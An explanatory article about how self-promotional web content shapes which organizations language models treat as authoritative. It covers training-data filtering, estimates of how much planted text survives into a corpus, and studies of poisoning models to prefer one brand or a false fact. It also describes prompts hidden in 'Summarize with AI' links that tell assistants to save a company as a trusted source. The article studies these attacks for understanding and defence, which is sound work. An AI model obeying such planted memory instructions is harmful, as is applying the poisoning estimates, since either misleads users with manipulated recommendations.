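# Self-promotional web content and which organizations language models treat as authoritative

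## How an organization's claims about itself reach a model

Self-promotional web content is text in which an organization, or someone acting for it, describes that organization favorably. Examples include company home pages, press releases and "best of" lists in which the publisher ranks itself first. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in a great deal of this text because developers train them on web pages and many assistants also search the web when a user asks a question. What an organization writes about itself can therefore affect which companies a model names, which pages it cites and what it presents as fact.

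Such a claim is about an *entity*, meaning a named organization, brand, product or person. Here, a model "believes" that a firm leads its market if its answers regularly treat that as true, which need not imply that the model has a mind.

### What a model has stored and what it reads

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the sum

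L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this sum refers to the publisher of the document. A sentence from a brochure counts the same, token for token, as a sentence from an encyclopedia, unless the developer removes it beforehand or changes how often it appears.

Most of the text that language models train on comes from the web. OpenAI says it trains its models on publicly available internet text, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Anthropic lists a similar mix for Claude Fable 5, plus synthetic data from other models. The delay between publication and training can be short. In its training-data summary for Claude Opus 5, dated August 3, 2026, Anthropic (2026) says its crawlers collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026, so a slogan published in spring 2026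 could already be in the model.

After pretraining, *post-training* uses example conversations and people's judgments of the model's answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. This shapes how the assistant talks about companies, but much of what it has stored about any particular company probably comes from pretraining.

An assistant can also work from text it has just received. In *retrieval*, software fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the model's input with the question. In a *search agent*, the model writes its own search queries, reads the results, may search again, and composes an answer from what it found. The model's parameters do not change, and the fetched pages are gone when the conversation ends unless another part of the system saved them.

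The system prompt of Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation, illustrates the difference between what a model learns in training and what it reads in its input. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a passage in which Anthropic explains a suspension and some export controls that came after the training data ended. Anthropic writes that "Claude knows about them only from this notice." The model can discuss the events if it has the notice or a web search, and otherwise has no information about them.

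Stored claims and retrieved claims also last for different lengths of time. OpenAI trains each new generation of foundation models from scratch on a new dataset, so a false claim does not automatically pass from one generation to the next. But the page it came from may still be online when the next crawl begins.

Users can seldom tell which kind of knowledge they are getting or who it came from. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 assistant replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a response from the user. It found that 31.9% of the replies appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% included a written web address. The second figure could be too low for today's assistants, because the conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and the saved records may lack some links that users saw on screen, but only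 a very large undercount would close the gap.

### Claims of status

A *self-published claim of status* is a statement of rank, award, partnership, approval or expertise that comes from the organization it benefits, or from someone acting for it. Suppose a firm called Pellworth Kilns sells pottery kilns. (The firm is invented, and so is everything it boasts of.) Its website might carry these lines:

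- Rank: "Pellworth is Europe's leading maker of studio kilns."
- Award: "Winner of the 2025 Golden Hearth Prize."
- Partnership: "Official kiln partner of the National Ceramics Museum."
- Official approval: "Certified by the Ministry of Crafts."

If the museum announces the partnership on its own site, the announcement is a *third-party endorsement*, which is the same kind of statement from a party that Pellworth does not control.

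Any of the four lines might be honest. If Pellworth sells more studio kilns in Europe than anyone else, the first line is a fair description. If it is one of five firms of similar size, "leading" is an exaggeration, though one that is hard to refute because the word doesn't specify a measure. Or the claim may be plainly false, like that of the journalist who called himself a hot-dog-eating champion on his own website. The wording can be identical in all three cases, so a model that has only the sentence can't tell them apart.

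An organization can mislead readers about who is making a claim even when the claim is true. Pellworth could set up a site called Independent Kiln Reviews and publish there, under an invented reviewer's name, that its kilns are the best in Europe. Even if they are, readers would not know that the verdict came from Pellworth and would give it more weight than it deserves. Two established versions of this practice rely on a real publisher's reputation. In an *advertorial*, an advertiser pays for promotion that looks like a news article. *Paid to Look Like Truth (2026)*, a study of advertorials in news outlets, found that health products and services were the largest category, at 44.5%. The other version is a page that an outside party places on a trusted website to exploit the site's reputation and rank higher in search. Google has had a policy against this since 2024 and restated the policy's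 purpose in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026).

Many customer reviews are the third-party endorsements they appear to be, but not all. Google (2025) warns in its guidelines for the people who rate the quality of its search results that anyone can write a review, including the website's owner or somebody the business has hired.

### Three judgments that are easy to confuse

An assistant answering a question about kilns may need to judge whether to believe a source, whether a firm leads its field, or whether to recommend that firm. These questions can require different answers.

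Whether a company's website is reliable depends on the claim. Pellworth's website is probably the best source for the maximum temperature of a Pellworth kiln, but a poor source on whether Pellworth makes the best kilns. Whether Pellworth leads its field depends on how it compares with its rivals, not on how candid its marketing is, since a market leader can publish misleading brochures. A recommendation also depends on the person asking. Even if Pellworth leads the field, a schoolteacher with a small budget and an ordinary wall socket may need a different kiln.

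Google makes some of the same distinctions when it asks its raters to consider *expertise* (whether the creator has the necessary knowledge or skill), *authoritativeness* (whether the creator or site is known as a go-to source on the topic) and *trust* (whether the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable). Trust matters most, so Google considers a financial scam untrustworthy even if the scammer is highly skilled and known as the go-to source on running scams. Authoritativeness can be very narrow. For example, a local shop's own profile page may be the authoritative source for what it has on sale today. The guidelines are for judging web pages and do not settle which product suits a given buyer. Google's John Mueller has said that they are not a guide to search ranking either (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026).

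The distinction between trustworthiness and expertise is older than web search. In *Credibility and Computing Technology*, Tseng and Fogg (1999) reviewed decades of research and reported broad agreement that these are the two main components of credibility. Trustworthiness is about good intentions and lack of bias, and expertise is about knowledge and competence. One of their examples resembles a compromised shopping assistant. Travelers consult an information kiosk and later discover that it lists only restaurants that pay the kiosk's owner. The listings may be accurate, but payment determined which restaurants were included.

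### Presumed and reputed credibility

Tseng and Fogg also distinguish types of credibility by their source, and two are relevant here. *Presumed credibility* rests on general assumptions about a type of source. For example, people tend to assume that friends tell the truth and that car salespeople may not. *Reputed credibility* rests on what third parties report, through awards, titles, test results or, on the web, links from other sites. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* gives a ".org" address as a web example of presumed credibility and an award from *PC Magazine* as a web example of reputed credibility.

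(The scheme has two more types. *Surface credibility* comes from simple inspection, such as the look of a page, and *experienced credibility* from first-hand use over time. The second is mostly closed to a language model, which has never fired a pot.)

In one experiment that Tseng and Fogg describe, people found a technology more credible when researchers called it a "specialist" rather than a "generalist", although only the label differed.

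These theories describe human perception, and whether they carry over to language models has to be tested. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 openly downloadable models. They gave each model two conflicting statements about a fictional entity, attributed the statements to different fictional sources, and measured how much the attribution changed the model's answer. Because both the facts and the sources were invented, the models had no stored information about either. To test presumed credibility, they varied the type of source and found that models rank the types in a fairly consistent order. To test reputed credibility, they varied features such as a newspaper's circulation.

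Self-published claims of status blur the distinction. On Pellworth's own site, "Winner of the 2025 Golden Hearth Prize" looks like evidence of reputed credibility because someone else awards the prize, but Pellworth is the only source for the claim. A careful reader would check the prize-giver's own list of winners rather than take the firm's word for it.

### Why a model cannot simply ignore self-description

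Disregarding whatever organizations say about themselves would not work, because there is little else to read about many of them. A firm that opened last month has a website and perhaps a press release, but no news coverage or customer reviews. Google tells its raters that small websites may have little or no reputation information, which "is not indicative of high or low quality," and that many local businesses and community organizations rely on word of mouth.

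Self-description also makes up a large part of the text used to train models. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, for English-language websites with an "about" page. They found 10.3 million. Their classifier labeled 7.7 million of these as belonging to organizations and the rest as belonging to individuals.

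*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens by type of page. Product pages made up 11.5% of the tokens, organizations' news and announcements 3.4%, and organizations' "about" pages 1.7%. Together these three types made up about a sixth of the corpus, compared with 9.0% for news articles and 3.6% for encyclopedia-style articles. Much of this text is ordinary information (the product category even includes university course descriptions), so the total doesn't measure how much self-promotion a model reads. Still, the paper notes in its definition of the "about" page that such text "is not verified and may contain self-promotion."

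A model without any of the text that organizations write about themselves would lack basic information about most small organizations, such as what they do, where they are and what they sell. It would still have information about large ones, because other people write about them. Excluding self-descriptions would therefore favor large, established organizations, even if it also reduced false claims.

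Google tells its raters to use what a website says about itself as a starting point, but to be skeptical of it, particularly where there is a clear conflict of interest. If reputable independent sources disagree with the website, raters should believe the independent sources. Google also shows them how to search for a company while excluding the company's own pages from the results. This advice is sensible, but preferring independent sources helps only when an outsider has written something. If nobody has, raters have only the company's own claims, and a firm that wants to look well reviewed can publish the missing material itself.

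### Three routes into an answer

An organization's claim can reach an assistant's answer through training data, through retrieved pages, or through the assistant's saved memory of a particular user.

| Route | How the claim gets in | Whose answers it can change | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A crawler collects the page and the developer trains on it | Every user's | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
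| Retrieved pages | A search at the time of the question returns the page | Those of anyone whose question brings the page up | As long as searches keep returning it |
| Saved memory | The assistant stores a note during a conversation | One user's | Until someone deletes the note |

Saved memory is the newest of these routes. Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, including a user's preferred format, project details, and standing instructions such as "cite sources when summarizing research." Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add themselves to those notes, usually through a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. The button links to an assistant and includes a prompt in the link's address, so the assistant opens with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the visitor expects, followed by an instruction to remember the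 company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it will treat it in later conversations as the visitor's own preference.

Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this sort from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available. The count shows that companies are trying this, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviors people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked.

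The prompts were written to produce different judgments. An education service wanted the assistant to believe it and remember it as "a trusted source for citations". A planning service claimed to lead its field, asking to be "the universal lead platform for event planning". Others told the assistant to recommend their company first.

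## How promotional text gets into a training corpus

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before a model trains on any of it. Reflection, an AI company, began with 245 billion raw web pages for its model Beam and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection then reduced the general English part of that collection from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion, keeping about one token in fifteen. An organization's claim about itself can influence pretraining only if a page containing it is kept.

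Suppose a company called Pellworth Kilns has three pages online. The first is an "about" page that calls the firm Europe's leading maker of studio kilns. The second is a press release about its Golden Hearth Prize. The third is a *self-promotional listicle*, an article called "The 7 Best Pottery Kilns of 2026" that puts a Pellworth kiln at the top. What happens to these pages at each step is inferred from how that step works, but the figures come from real pipelines.

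Developers arrange the steps in different orders. This section follows the order in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report that describes in detail the data pipeline for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

### From web page to plain text

Olmo 3's web text comes from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from December 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. A crawler misses sites whose owners block it. A newspaper that sells its articles has a reason to block crawlers, whereas a kiln maker wants people to find its pages. Pellworth would probably leave all three open to crawlers, although a crawler might never visit a new site that few others link to.

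Common Crawl saves the code that a server sends without running the page's scripts. The Olmo developers used a program called Resiliparse to extract the readable text from that code, leaving out menus and other *boilerplate*. jusText, an early tool that *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes as still competitive, identifies boilerplate by how densely a passage uses very common words.

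This step should keep ordinary paragraphs, so most of the text in Pellworth's "about" page and press release would remain. It would remove a picture of the prize medal and might remove a slogan in the page header. If Pellworth discloses only in the listicle's footer that it makes the top-ranked kiln, the program may remove the disclosure and keep the ranking.

### Rules about length, repetition and language

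The Olmo developers next removed pages at addresses on a blocklist for spam and adult content, and documents that were too short or too long or had too many symbols or too few letters. They also removed pages with a lot of internal repetition or common spam phrases, and everything a language classifier did not recognize as English. These rules cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.

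Such rules remove a somewhat larger share of organizations' pages than of individuals' pages. Lucy and colleagues, who collected the websites with "about" pages, tested the rules DeepMind devised for its model Gopher. The rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can afford editors. But organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and they had fewer of the everyday words, such as "the" and "with", that the rules check for.

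The line of business made a bigger difference. The rules removed 19% of pages from sites about law, 40% from online stores and 47% from sites about women's fashion. (The test used a random page from each site, not the "about" page, so it describes company websites in general.)

A two-line "about" page could easily fail the length rule. Pellworth's press release is more likely to pass because it consists of full sentences. The listicle is long enough, but it might look too repetitive because its seven entries all use the same headings for price, pros and cons.

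The language filter should not remove the pages of a firm that writes in English for English readers. A Taiwanese kiln maker's pages would be at more risk, even if its site were in English. One language filter that Lucy and colleagues tested, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages. In other cases, the filters misclassified English text that contained the names of products, people or places.

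### Copies and near-copies

The web is full of duplicates, and developers remove them so that a model doesn't spend its training on the same text. In *Olmo 3* this *deduplication* had three parts:

- Removing exact copies took out 67% of the remaining documents.
- Removing near-identical documents took out another 23% of what was left. From each group, the developers kept the version that Common Crawl had collected most recently.
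- Removing repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, about 80 English words, took out 14% of the text. At least one occurrence of each passage stayed in.

The corpus now had 9.7 billion documents.

Deduplication would affect the press release most. If 200 news sites post Pellworth's announcement word for word, deduplication would remove nearly all the copies. A few might survive, because the developers searched for near-copies only within each of 32 separate portions of the data. The "about" page would probably survive as a single copy in its latest wording, so if Pellworth had changed "a leading maker" to "the leading maker", the corpus would keep the bolder claim.

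These deduplication methods compare wording rather than claims, so ten lists that name the same winner in different words count as ten documents. A firm that commissions ten separately written articles therefore gets more text into the corpus than one that distributes the same article ten times.

### What quality classifiers reward

After the rules come *quality classifiers*, small models that give every page a score. Developers keep the high scorers. What counts as quality depends on the examples that the classifier learned from:

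- The classifier from DCLM, an open research project on training data, looks for text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.
- The FineWeb-Edu classifier imitates the ratings that a larger model, Llama 3, gave to web pages for educational value.
- The Olmo 3 classifier learned from chats with AI assistants and from answers in a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Its negative examples were ordinary web text.

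The DCLM and Olmo 3 classifiers use a method called fastText. In simplified form, it computes

score = σ(w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n)

where each v is a list of numbers standing for a word or short phrase on the page, w is a set of learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If Pellworth changes "a small maker of studio kilns" to "the leading maker of studio kilns", a few of the terms change. Nothing in the formula depends on how many kilns the firm has sold.

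In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated web page with a planted comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page passed the Olmo 3 classifier with a score of about 0.003, roughly 300 times the threshold for its topic. The classifier scores the whole page, so one false sentence in otherwise normal text makes little difference.

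Wettig and colleagues measured which kinds of page these classifiers favor. Their tool, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A large language model labeled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a small model to predict those labels from a page's text and URL. "About" pages have their own format, press releases fall under organizational news, and the listicle format covers any article written as a list. The researchers used each classifier to select the 30 billion tokens it scored highest from the 200-billion-token corpus described earlier.

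| Format | Share of tokens before | After DCLM's classifier | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Organizations' news, including press releases | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Listicles | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Organizations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 6.9% | 15.2% |

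Product pages, organizational news and "about" pages together fell from 16.6% of the corpus to 3.7% after filtering with DCLM's classifier and to 8.1% with FineWeb-Edu's. The share of listicles stayed about the same. Since the classifiers kept only about 15% of all tokens, DCLM's kept about 15% of listicle text but under 3% of the text on "about" pages, judging by the table. FineWeb-Edu's kept roughly 14% of listicle text and 12% of the text on "about" pages.

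So the best-of list may be the Pellworth page most likely to be kept, at least by a classifier like DCLM's. This may be because a list comparing seven kilns reads much like an assistant's answer to a shopping question. But the figures cover all listicles, including travel tips and lists of films, and do not show how many come from a company that ranks itself first.

A high score can also multiply a page's influence. The Olmo developers divided each topic into 20 quality tiers and repeated the higher tiers more often, which adds the same sentences to the training sum again each time. In an example curve from the report, the bottom 40% of text is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. The developers sorted pages by topic, not format, so Pellworth's listicle would compete with both advertisements and independent tests on its topic.

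Some marketing reaches the top quality tiers. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label documents for 18 properties, including commercial bias on a five-step scale. They applied the labels to 10,000 documents from each quality tier of Nemotron-CC, a widely used corpus. Even the tier called "high" contained documents with heavy commercial bias or pure marketing. They checked their labels against another AI model's, not people's, so the amount is uncertain. But the finding fits what the quality classifiers measure, since a clear explanation of how kilns hold heat can be educational and still be a sales pitch.

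Reflection found the open classifiers weak by its own standard. On a small set of pages that its staff had picked to expose mistakes, DCLM's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one about 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's about 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Reflection's own classifier, trained on a language model's decisions to keep or drop pages, scored 91%. But the company's main test was whether a classifier's choices made training more efficient, and its classifier's choices made training 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's did. Keeping pages that make false claims in clear prose would not necessarily hurt a classifier's result on that test.

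Developers could ask a model to judge accuracy directly. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another pipeline, treats factual accuracy as a separate criterion and lists it as missing from DCLM and C4, an older web corpus. A capable model would presumably catch the comment about gravity. It would do worse with Pellworth's prize, because the page alone can't show whether the firm won it.

### Rewriting by another model

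Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages into cleaner prose, then train on the result. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text. They split pages into passages of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each in the style of Wikipedia.

Crude attacks mostly failed. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a nonsense trigger word attached to harmful material survived in 6.7%. But claims that one company is better than a rival survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. These claims were meant for *belief manipulation*, which means adding training text that makes a model favor one entity or claim for every user, without a trigger phrase.

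Pellworth's claims are of this kind, so they would probably survive fairly often too. Rewriting might even help them, because "Pellworth is Europe's leading maker of studio kilns" sounds more neutral in an encyclopedia's style than in a brochure's, even though the paraphrasing model has not checked it.

### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues also estimated the whole journey, for one particular kind of text. They considered someone who posts promotional or false comments on other people's websites in the hope that a model will train on them. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the *inclusion probability*, the chance that text someone tries to place on a web page ends up in a finished training corpus:

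P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text is captured, if accepted) × P(page survives the filters, if captured)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4%. To test whether extraction keeps planted comments, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then extracted the text with Resiliparse. The planted text remained 71.9% of the time.

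They estimated the last factor with the Olmo 3 filters. Of the pages that reached each step, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% passed the language filter and 47.1% passed the quality classifier. Deduplication removed none of the rest. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5%. The full calculation is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%.

To get n documents into the corpus, an attacker must try about n divided by this probability. Graf and colleagues set n at 250, the number Alexandra Souly and colleagues had found to be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. That requires 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. Allowing for error, Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

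Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. The attacker would need to get only about 6,300 comments posted (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

However, in a separate count from the same snapshot, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (about 23%) let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those would need to try about 820,000 pages. The 0.13% also doesn't account for rewriting by the developer. If a developer rephrased every page and 65.3% of the claims survived, the probability would fall to about 0.09%.

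The researchers tested posting on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, rather than on live sites. Their inclusion estimate therefore leaves out spam protection that real sites may run. It also relies on one developer's filters. In an experiment separate from that estimate, they trained small models on planted text, which shifted the models' preferences.

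### Why advertisements did not get through

The same researchers checked whether an advertiser could get into the corpus by buying *programmatic advertisements*, which automated exchanges place on many websites at once. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty containers, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

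They then loaded 10,000 pages in a program that does run scripts. Most slots filled, but three quarters of them held an embedded page whose contents do not appear in the host page's text. About 6% had readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser.

The test excluded sponsored articles and other advertising that a publisher places itself. A sponsored article is part of the page's main text, so extraction would probably treat it like any other article. It is therefore likely to help a company influence a model, while a banner ad would not.

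### An organization's own website

Pellworth can publish on its own site without anyone's permission, so the first factor in the formula is 1. The other two factors are rates for comments on other people's pages, and there are several reasons not to apply them to Pellworth's own pages. The result they would give, that about 4% of its pages end up in the corpus, is therefore not a reliable estimate.

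Pellworth's claims may have better odds of getting into a training corpus. They would be in a page's main text, which extraction programs aim to keep, while comments sit at the edge of the page. The language filter would also matter less. Graf and colleagues sampled pages from all of Common Crawl, and many of those that failed this filter were presumably not in English.

The quality classifier may have the opposite effect. It scores whole pages, so a comment on a travel blog benefits from the post above it. Pellworth's "about" page has only its own promotional text, and such pages can fare poorly, according to Wettig and colleagues' figures. The formula also assumes that a crawler has visited the page, because the researchers sampled pages already in Common Crawl, which might not include a new company's site.

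Pellworth could try to improve its chances by running its drafts through the filters, several of which are public. Graf and colleagues tried this with comments, which GPT-4.1 revised over several rounds with feedback on what had survived, but survival did not rise significantly. Pellworth has far more to adjust than a commenter with a few dozen words on someone else's page, because it controls the entire page and can publish as many versions as it likes.

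## How promotional text in training changes a model's preferences

Suppose a training corpus contains many pages stating that Pellworth makes better kilns than Marlock (both companies are invented). Training on these pages makes the model more likely to produce that claim. Whether this changes what an assistant tells its users depends on how much of this text there is, what other text the corpus contains on the subject, and post-training.

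Most research on how promotional text changes a model's preferences uses belief manipulation. Researchers train a model on planted text that favors one of two rivals, then test which rival the model prefers.

### Measuring a preference

Simply asking a model which brand is better doesn't work well as a test. A model fresh from pretraining tends to continue text rather than answer questions, and a finished assistant may reply that it depends. Researchers therefore compare two sentences that differ only in the order of the names. For a question x, such as "Which kilns last longer, Pellworth's or Marlock's?", they calculate

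d = log p("Pellworth kilns last longer than Marlock kilns" | x) − log p("Marlock kilns last longer than Pellworth kilns" | x)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. If d is above zero, the model prefers Pellworth on that question. The model's score is the percentage of questions on which it prefers the planted side.

Both sentences contain the same words, so differences in length and vocabulary mostly cancel out. One sentence may still be more probable because it starts with a more familiar name. To correct for this, researchers train a *clean* model the same way but without the planted text, and subtract its score.

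The score counts how often a model prefers one side, not how strongly, so a sentence twice as probable as its opposite counts the same as one a thousand times as probable. The test also supplies both names, whereas a schoolteacher might ask an assistant for a good kiln without naming any firm. A model that prefers Pellworth to Marlock in the test might not mention either firm in its answer.

### The first pretraining experiment

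In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to plant preferences during pretraining and test whether those preferences lasted through post-training. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted.

The planted text covered 50 product comparisons, such as HP over Epson and Fitbit over Garmin, and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted answer was always wrong. One claimed that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers. The researchers planted 40 of these and kept the other 10 for testing.

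The models then went through post-training with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from example answers, and *preference training*, in which it learns which of two answers is better. Afterwards, they still favored the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model, asked whether Texas is larger than California, answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave a wrong area for each state. The question contained no trigger phrase, so anyone who asked it could have received that answer.

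The conditions favored the attacker. At 0.1%, an attacker would need to plant a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus. The planted texts were also written as chatbot conversations, with the formatting codes of five existing models, which company websites don't contain. The researchers tried lower rates only for a different attack, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish. That attack still worked at 0.001%. They showed that planted brand preferences can survive post-training, but they did not establish how little text is needed to produce them.

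### Smaller amounts and plainer text

Graf and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of planted text. They planted preferences for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They set the *token poison rate*, the share of training tokens that come from planted text, at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 questions with favorable answers, planted 40 and tested the model on the other 20. For post-training, they used supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples.

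The table gives the difference from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, for three of the five sizes.

| Model size | Before post-training, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
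| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Take the 1.3-billion-parameter model at the 0.01% rate. Before post-training it preferred the planted company 71.2% of the time, against 52.5% for the clean model. After post-training the figures were 54.6% and 51.3%. The fraction of the effect that remained is

retention = (54.6 − 51.3) / (71.2 − 52.5) = 3.3 / 18.7 ≈ 0.18

Post-training removed more than four fifths of the effect, leaving the planted company with about three extra wins in every hundred comparisons. The 65-million-parameter model kept 58% of its shift at the same rate.

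A three-point difference is small on a 60-question test, and some of it could be chance. But all 15 combinations of model size and planting rate in the full results show a positive difference after post-training, which would be surprising if none of the effect remained. This is weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments would give, because the three rates at each size are compared with the same clean model. At 1.3 billion parameters, planting a hundred times as much text made almost no difference to how much of the effect remained.

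The format of the planted text also affected whether its influence lasted through post-training. Graf and colleagues compared text labeled "User" and "Assistant", text labeled "Q" and "A", and unlabeled text. At the 0.1% rate, all three raised preferences by 17 to 21 points before post-training. Afterwards, in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the labeled formats still had effects of 2.6 and 2.2 points, while the unlabeled text had none (−0.3). The unlabeled text is the closest of the three to ordinary web prose, but all three consist of a question and an answer, which makes them more like a chat than a brochure is.

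The drop may partly reflect a change in the test questions, which had the same format as the planted text before post-training and a chat format afterwards. A preference that a model had learned only in the first format would look weaker in a chat, even if it had not disappeared.

### What post-training does to brand preferences

Retention fell as the models in this experiment grew, but the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the effect may not vanish in a large commercial model. Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear pattern by size for belief manipulation.

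Post-training can also change a model's brand preferences when nobody has tried to plant them. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) compared versions of three open models saved after each stage of training. Each version chose from a short list that included the market's best-known brand and a brand that many finished assistants recommend instead. Supervised fine-tuning mostly didn't change the choice. Preference training then shifted it toward the commonly recommended brand by 11 to 24 points, depending on the model. Yet the training data contained almost no brand comparisons. A search of 260,000 answer pairs used to train one of the models, OLMo 3, found only three in which the better answer named the commonly recommended brand.

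Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the planted preferences but did not change these, presumably because ordinary brand preferences come from far more text, and far more varied text, than 40 planted answers. Differences in model size and in the tests may also have contributed.

This makes the outcome hard for Pellworth to control. Even if its pages make a pretrained model more likely to recommend its kilns, preference training could strengthen or reverse that effect for reasons unrelated to the pages. Text about a brand's fame also may not lead to recommendations. When Parikh prompted one pretrained model with "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples. After "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20. Pellworth might gain more from pages that recommend its kilns for a specific use than from pages that call it a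 leading brand, though nobody has tested this with planted text.

### Share of the corpus or number of tokens

Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion, a poison rate of 0.001% means 100 million planted tokens, or about 200,000 pages of 500 tokens each. A rate of 0.01% means 2 million pages. A kiln maker is unlikely to publish that much. Someone posting 50-token comments on other people's websites would need 2 million of them in the corpus even at the lower rate. At the 0.13% inclusion probability given earlier, that would take about 1.5 billion attempts.

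These figures assume that the share of the whole corpus determines the effect. The results from Graf and colleagues suggest that, before post-training, the number of planted tokens matters more. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so

planted tokens ≈ 40 × parameters × poison rate

This table puts eight of the 15 combinations in order of the number of planted tokens.

| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of corpus | Shift before post-training |
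|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 |

The shift grows with the number of planted tokens and levels off at a few million. The shifts are similar in the rows with 260,000 and 284,000 tokens, even though the planted share differs by a factor of ten.

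If the pattern held for a 10-trillion-token corpus, 5,000 to 10,000 pages might produce the full shift before post-training, and a determined marketing department could publish that many. But this estimate extrapolates to a corpus nearly 200 times larger than any in the experiment. The number of promotional tokens also does not predict how much of the effect survives post-training. In the smallest model, 260,000 tokens left an effect of 5.5 points, while 284,000 tokens left 1.5 points in the 709-million-parameter model.

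Repetition of the planted texts is another reason for caution. Each model had only 40different texts per pair of companies, at about 50 tokens each, so every text would have to appear around 2,600 times to make up 5.2 million tokens. Deduplication would remove nearly all of those copies, so a real campaign would need thousands of differently worded pages.

### Competing text about the same subject

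A third possibility is that the shift depends on the planted share of all text about the entity. The comparison between 260,000 and 284,000 tokens counts against a simple version of this idea. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 11 times as much text as the smallest model, presumably including about 11 times as much ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus. That should have diluted the planted claims, but the shift was no smaller. Larger models may learn more from each example, though, which could hide the dilution. The planted texts also compared the manufacturers directly, for example on which is better for cargo airlines, and the ordinary text may have contained few such comparisons for either model.

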